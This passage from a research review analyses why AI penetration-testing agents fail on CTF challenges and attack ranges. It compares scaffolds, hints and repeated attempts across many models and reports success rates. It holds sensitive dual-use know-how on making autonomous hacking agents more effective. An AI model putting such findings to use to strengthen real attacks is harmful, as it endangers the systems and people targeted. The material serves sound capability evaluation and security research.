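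Three failed runs with the older PentestGPT and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 give clearer examples of poor choices. In all three, the agent stuck with an approach that was not working. In one, it found a file named after the password but tried the file's misleading contents instead. In another, it did forget earlier work and analysed the same network recording again, but the run finally stalled because the agent misread a web address as a location in a program's memory. Better recall would have saved some time but might not have solved the machine.

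### Separate records of facts and plans

Other researchers have had more success with scaffolds that keep a structured record of the attack. In *Staying on the Attack Path*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent called Intentest, which stores verified facts as points in a graph. Each line of investigation must start from facts already in the graph, so the agent cannot base a plan on an assumption. Another component suggests next steps by comparing the current graph with records of past attacks.

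The researchers ran Intentest and five other systems on CTF web challenges. All six used DeepSeek V4 Pro and had a limit of 40 rounds, where a round is one cycle of assembling the context, acting and recording the result. The percentages they reported imply that there were 34 challenges.

| System | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentest | 100% | 90.9% | 75.0% | 88.2% |
| VulnBot | 72.7% | 36.4% | 25.0% | 44.1% |
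| Claude Code | 81.8% | 45.5% | 0% | 41.2% |

Intentest solved twice as many challenges as VulnBot, the best of the other systems. It solved 9 of the 12 hard challenges and VulnBot solved 3, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

A better record might prevent the errors seen in VulnBot's failed runs. VulnBot sometimes declared success before it had retrieved the flag. It confused its own machine with the target, and it overlooked a flag in the middle of a long output. It also followed the same routine for every target and repeated stages it had already finished.

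Once the scaffold had reduced confusion about the state of the attack, most of Intentest's remaining failures resembled capability gaps. On the hard challenges, it lacked the detailed knowledge of web frameworks needed to combine several flaws. On the one medium challenge it failed, it found the file with the flag but could not gain the privileges to read it.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the graph, because Wang and colleagues could not remove it without rebuilding the agent. When they removed the component that suggests next steps, Intentest solved the same challenges, but its successful runs took an average of 11 rounds instead of 7. They attribute its higher success rate to the graph and the scheduler together, mainly because VulnBot lacks a graph. But VulnBot also has different tools and divides up work differently.

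Persistence may explain part of the gap with Claude Code. Its prompt stated that it could give up and that some challenges might have no answer. On hard challenges, it stopped after an average of 20.5 rounds, about half the limit. Intentest's successful runs on hard challenges took only 9.4 rounds on average, so forgetting over very long runs can hardly be the whole explanation either.

In *MazeRunner*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gain on deeper targets. Their agent keeps tasks and clues in a permanent store, and a separate session of the model reviews failures and suggests corrections. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and up to 20 million tokens per run, it completed 47.7% of the subtasks on ten recent practice machines, compared with 36.2% for PentestGPT v2 and 34.2% for Claude Code. MazeRunner gained full control of two machines. The other agents gained full control of none,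 and often repeated failed attempts or stopped before trying another route. The experiment tested the store and the reviewer only in combination, so it does not show which of them helped.

More surprisingly, PentestGPT v2 barely outperformed a general coding agent when Li and colleagues retested it, despite having an attack tree, a difficulty score and an external memory. They attribute its much higher scores in the original study to solutions that the agent found online, and they told every agent in the retest not to look for any. Online solutions may not fully explain those scores, since Deng and colleagues also entered PentestGPT v2 in a live contest with newly released machines, and it completed 10 of 13. But unofficial solutions can appear during a contest too, so the retest is a reason to be less confident that the planning and memory components produced the gains.

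### Do planning failures persist whatever the model?

Deng and colleagues argue that planning failures in almost any model have the same root cause, which is that agents cannot judge how difficult a line of attack is. They think better models alone will not remove this problem, but elsewhere they acknowledge that future models may solve tasks the researchers now consider hard.

The paper's own results show that the model has a large effect. On the GOAD network, four general hacking scaffolds took no hosts with GPT-4o, one each with GPT-5, and one or two each with GPT-5.2 in thinking mode. The scaffolds still had no way to judge difficulty, so the newer models must have overcome some obstacles themselves. Even with GPT-5.2, each scaffold failed to take at least three of the five hosts.

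Models released in 2026 have since gone much further in AISI's comparatively simple scaffolds. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, and GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in runs that typically took over 40 hours, whereas PentestGPT v2 took about three hours on GOAD. The scaffold still has to manage the agent's memory in such long runs, but the models could follow a plan through many dependent stages without a separate system to score each branch's difficulty.

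This rules out the strong version of the claim, that models cannot carry out deep attacks without a special planning component. Poor planning may still cause some failures. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed four of its ten attempts at The Last Ones, and Opus 5 made no progress on Enigma. Planning aids may also remain useful for weaker and cheaper models, such as those used by Intentest and MazeRunner. But lessons from one generation of models may not apply to the next. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that the main source of failure shifted between two generations of Google's Gemini Flash models.

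## Do failures come from one missing discovery?

An agent can also fail because it never makes a discovery that the rest of the attack depends on. In the saffron example, an agent that never thinks to unpack the archive will not find the recipe, even if it makes no mistakes and has a thousand turns left. Making it more reliable at each stage would not help, because it lacks a fact or idea.

### How to tell a missing discovery from accumulated error

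Suppose an attack has 22 stages, an agent has a 90% chance of completing each one, and a single failure ends the run. The agent finishes about 10% of its runs. Its failures occur throughout the attack, with 10% of runs ending at the first stage, 9% at the second and about 4% at the tenth. A hint that guarantees success at one stage raises the overall success rate by only about one percentage point.

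Now suppose another agent completes 21 of the stages every time it reaches them, but stage 5 requires a discovery that it makes in only 10% of runs. It also finishes 10% of its runs, but all its failures occur at stage 5. Extra turns do not help once it has run out of ideas. A hint that supplies the discovery raises its success rate to 100%.

The hint is the most informative of these signs. Many runs can also fail at the same stage because the agent lacks the skill to complete it, and then telling the agent what to do would not be enough.

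Repeated attempts provide another test. An agent might succeed in 10% of runs on average on each of two sets of tasks. In the first set, every task has 22 stages like those above and errors in different runs are independent, so ten attempts at a task have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of at least one success. In the second set, the agent always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, so ten attempts at every task still solve only 10% of them.

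This test shows whether failures persist, but not why. An agent that makes a necessary discovery by luck in 10% of runs has a 65% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, the same as an agent that fails 90% of runs through independent errors. If an agent always fails a task, it may be missing a discovery or a skill, or the task itself may be broken.

### Repeated attempts at web challenges

In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 three times on each of 30 XBOW web challenges. They had already solved every challenge by hand, so all were solvable. They compared a single agent with two larger systems, one that added an evaluator to check each command before it ran and another that added both the evaluator and a planner.

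| System | Solved in all three runs | Solved in one or two | Never solved | Successful runs (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 12 | 7 | 11 | 45 |
| With evaluator | 14 | 5 | 11 | 50 |
| With evaluator and planner | 16 | 3 | 11 | 53 |

The full system succeeded in 59% of its runs. If its chance of success had been 59% on every challenge, about 22 challenges would have had mixed results. Only three did, so the outcome depended mostly on the challenge.

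The evaluator and planner seem to have prevented occasional failures. The single agent failed 12 times on challenges that it solved in another run, while the full system had only 4 such failures. That improvement could be partly luck. But each system failed 33 times on challenges it never solved, so the extra components did not reduce that number.

More steps would probably not have helped much either. Each run could last up to 50 steps, but successful ones took only about 11 on average. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 had one attempt at each challenge, and it also solved 19 and struggled with the same kinds of flaw.

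These results are consistent with failures caused by a missing discovery, but some of the difficult challenges may have required a skill instead. For example, one category depends on sending requests at exactly the right moment. A newer model can also overcome persistent failures. The single agent solved only 9 challenges with the older GPT-4.1, so GPT-5 removed at least ten of its persistent failures.

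### A hint that helped one model and hindered its successor

The most direct evidence comes from *Beyond End-to-End Success*, in which Shao and colleagues tested whether agents could remember a value and use it later. The agent had to find a randomly generated value on a small simulated network, carry out 2, 8 or 20 required actions, and then use the value to reach the goal. The three versions were otherwise the same.

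Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15 of its runs, five at each length. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, succeeded in only 5 of 15. In nine of its ten failures, Flash never found the value, and it finished five of the six runs in which it did. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have concluded instead that Flash forgot the value.

A related task shows how easy this mistake is to make. Flash had to find a secret and use it later, and it succeeded in four of five short runs but only two of five long ones. It found the secret in every long run, but the long version also required it to find a route to the next service, and in three runs it didn't. In the two runs where it found the route, it used the secret correctly.

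Shao and colleagues first tried reminding Flash of the value just before it was needed. They learned little from this, because in most of the five pairs of runs at least one run failed before the reminder was due. They then read the transcripts and noticed that Flash often kept trying to log in to a remote-access service instead of exploring the web services that led to the value.

In their next hint, Shao and colleagues told the agent which services were web services and which one was for remote access. They did not reveal the value, its location or any login details. In the comparison runs, the agent received an equally long message with no useful information. Each pair of runs had the same simulated network and 8 required actions. The researchers fixed the design in advance and later repeated it unchanged with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

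| | Gemini 2.5 Flash (87 pairs) | Gemini 3.7 Flash (91 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the value, uninformative message | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Found the value, hint | 95.4% | 79.1% |
| Finished the task, uninformative message | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| Finished the task, hint | 94.3% | 30.8% |
| Finished, among all runs that found the value | 97.6% | 36.1% |

In 29 pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash runs, only the hinted run found the value, compared with 3 pairs in which only the other run found it. This difference is far too large to be due to chance. Nearly every run that found the value finished, so most of the failed runs failed because they didn't find it.

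Gemini 2.5 Flash made this discovery without help about two times in three, though. If its attempts were independent, at least one of three would find the value about 96% of the time, roughly as often as a single run with the hint. With only the repeated-attempts test, these failures would therefore have looked like random errors. A failure can come from a missing discovery even if the agent makes that discovery in another run.

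With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint made the agent less likely to find the value. In 20 pairs of runs, only one of the two runs found it, and in 19 of those pairs it was the run without the hint. The newer model almost always explored the right services by itself, and the hint may have drawn it away from an approach that was already working. The share of tasks it finished was also lower with the hint, at 30.8% compared with 44.0%, but that difference could be due to chance.

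Most runs with Gemini 3.7 Flash failed after finding the value, and Shao and colleagues did not identify the cause. The researchers do not report whether these later failures clustered at one stage, which would suggest another missing discovery or skill, or were spread across the required actions. The set-up may also have suited the newer model badly, because it limited each response to 1,024 tokens and ended a run after 12 consecutive responses in the wrong format.

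The experiment proves that one missing piece of information caused many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures on this task, but not that most failed attacks have the same cause. Shao and colleagues designed the task so that nothing after a certain point was possible without that information, whereas real networks often offer several routes. They also ran the large experiment only on the 8-action version, so it provides little evidence about longer chains. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all five of its 20-action runs, but even a model with a 55% success rate would do that about one time in twenty.

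### Clues that agents miss and systems they do not know

Sometimes an agent has the crucial clue but does not recognise it. This happened on Falafel, the practice machine where the original PentestGPT kept trying to crack a password. The scrambled password had an unusual form, which showed that the website would accept a different password as a match. The agent had this clue before it started trying to crack the password, so it did not need to search further.

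For PentestGPT v2, the reference library supplied the connection, much as a hint would. But Deng and colleagues also say that the original agent's growing record prevented it from looking at the clue again, so the long series of failed attempts may have made the discovery harder.

On PlayerTwo, the only one of the 13 machines that PentestGPT v2 failed to take over, the agent had no such clue. The machine runs a game service with its own protocol, which has no public documentation. The agent identified the service and tried three times to find a weakness by sending unexpected data. When all three attempts failed, the scaffold's difficulty score rose and the agent dropped this line of attack.

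Deng and colleagues conclude that the score cannot distinguish a difficult task, which a better search may solve, from a novel one that requires an original idea. They argue that novel tasks need reasoning that current systems lack. PlayerTwo is weak evidence for that claim because the scaffold stopped after three attempts, and a model might have worked out the protocol with more time. The claim also looks outdated because the GPT-6 Astra models have since designed their own experiments to get through Zero Energy, a range with no planned route to the goal.

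Some of PentestGPT v2's other failures also seem to come from missing ideas. With Claude Opus 4.5, it failed nine XBOW challenges. Five required unusual combinations of techniques that were not in the reference library. The other four required the agent to extract information slowly by timing the server's responses, which seems more a test of persistence or skill. In the live contest, it ran out of approaches on the three machines it failed to complete.

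A missing discovery early in an attack can also hide an agent's later abilities. The first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network of Cooling Tower and never had the chance to attack the industrial systems, so AISI warned that its failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking such systems. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Flash could not reuse a value that it had not found.

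The newer checkpoint later completed the range, which shows that a closely related model could handle the industrial part. This does not prove that the first checkpoint lacked only one discovery. According to Epoch AI, the April version was much stronger than the early one, so it may have been better at many stages. AISI could have tested whether a single discovery was missing by giving the first checkpoint a hint about the stage where it stopped.

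### The cost of finding where to attack

Agents find it harder to make a discovery when they look in the wrong place. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten websites with flaws based on real security incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same nine. None ever solved the tenth, in which the login details were in the history of a public code repository. The agents kept attacking the website directly and did not consider looking elsewhere.

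This failure has most of the signs of a missing discovery. It happened in every run with three different models, and a human tester solved the challenge by looking beyond the website. A hint to search public code would have been a good final test, but the researchers do not report trying one.

On another challenge, the discovery depended on luck. The flaw was an open folder that visitors could find by guessing its name. The agents wrote their own lists of guesses instead of using a standard program with a long list of common names. When their list lacked the right name, they turned to more sophisticated attacks that could not work, and failed. Across this challenge and two others, the models succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs. New attempts helped on this challenge because each one could produce a different list, but using a standard list would have been simpler.

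The researchers also gave the agents the whole domain that hosted the challenges, without saying which site to attack. The agents no longer solved all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They moved between sites, tested each one superficially and often failed to follow up promising leads. Not knowing where to start made these attacks less efficient but still possible, at only $1 to $10 per success.

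In a real investigation, the researchers gave an agent three web directories that an earlier scan had found and asked it to work out how an attacker had broken in. It made about 500 tool calls in an hour and found nothing, because it concentrated on those three directories. A human investigator then scanned for a much larger set of names and found an exposed administration page in about five minutes.

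The comparison was unfair to the agent because the investigator had watched it fail and had a list of 350,000 names, compared with about 60,000 in the original scan. Still, the result shows why hundreds of extra turns may achieve nothing. The three directories were also a kind of hint and, like the hint given to Gemini 3.7 Flash, may have steered the agent away from a better approach.

Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026) widened the search further in *CTFExplorer* by placing 40 vulnerable web services on one machine. They did not tell the agents what the services were or which flaws they had. Gemini 3 Pro recovered 11 of the 40 flags (27.5%), and the other five models recovered between 5 and 8.

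The models usually failed at finding or exploiting the flaw in a service, not at finding the service. The scaffold scanned the machine and sent agents to each service it found, and four of the six models worked through all 40 services within their budgets. Rani and colleagues did not give the models the same challenges one at a time, so it is unclear how much the wider search lowered the scores.

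The average cost ranged from $2.01 with DeepSeek V4 Pro to $5.16 with Claude Opus 4.5. If these are costs per service, each correct flag cost about $10 with DeepSeek and $13 with Gemini. Both are somewhat higher than the cost per success in the test by Wiz Research and Irregular, although that test used different challenges.

Two additional challenges, with five flags in total, included internal services that the agent could reach only after breaking into a public one. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each recovered two flags, and the other four models each recovered one. All the models could begin an attack but failed at most of the later stages. They may not have thought to look for a hidden service, or they may have found it and failed to break in.

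### Hints that were not enough

If most failures came from one missing discovery, telling an agent what to look for should often let it succeed. An early experiment in *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) found little sign of this. It divided each of 40 CTF challenges into smaller questions that led towards the flag. For example, one question asked which file contained the login details, and so told the agent that such a file existed.

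Across the eight models, the average success rate rose only from 9.7% without these questions to 10.9% with them. GPT-4o improved from 12.5% to 17.5% and the largest Llama model from 7.5% to 15.0%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15.0%. Each model had only one attempt per challenge, so each model's change could be due to chance. The run limits also differed. Models had 15 turns for the whole challenge without the questions and 5 turns per question with them.

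The questions sometimes helped with harder challenges. With three attempts and a more flexible command line, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 27.5% of the challenges with the questions and 20.0% without them. The hardest challenge it solved with the questions had taken the fastest human team 2 hours and 3 minutes, compared with 11 minutes for the hardest it solved without them.

On the most difficult challenge, which took the fastest human team nearly 25 hours, no model could carry out the right technique, even though the questions pointed to it. Zhang and colleagues say the models struggle to make "insights" that take experts time, but this challenge required several insights and the skill to combine them.

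Models have improved greatly since then. *CT0* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 27 of 33 Cybench challenges without this guidance. It had up to three attempts at each challenge and up to 300 interactions per attempt, so the improvement comes from larger limits, and possibly some shortcuts, as well as a better model.

Later studies have looked more closely at where runs stop. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, the best model reached only 35% of the checkpoints on average. Each run could last 60 steps, but the agents made most of their progress in the first 20. Across all the models, agents reached an average of 24.6% of the checkpoints on the machine where they did best, which followed a familiar attack pattern, and 10.1% on the one where they did worst, which required searching for hidden directories and recovering a login key.

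The early halt and the trouble with unusual machines suggest that the agents were missing discoveries, but the transcripts also contain other problems. Agents repeated failed commands, started over several times and redid work because they had not saved their results. Some broke into a machine and then looked for the flag without first gaining the privileges they needed. The study excluded expensive models, so stronger ones might have avoided some of these mistakes.

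There is clearer evidence of a common stopping point in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges and divided the work into eight stages, from identifying the file type to producing the flag. On hard challenges, the agents usually mapped the program's structure but did not understand what it did with its input or which input it would accept.

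More budget, persistence and reasoning effort turned few of these failed runs into successes. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked competence rather than resources. Their result supports the idea that failures cluster at particular stages, but understanding a program may require many connected inferences. A single hint might help an agent succeed if it has overlooked one important detail, but not if it cannot follow the program's logic.
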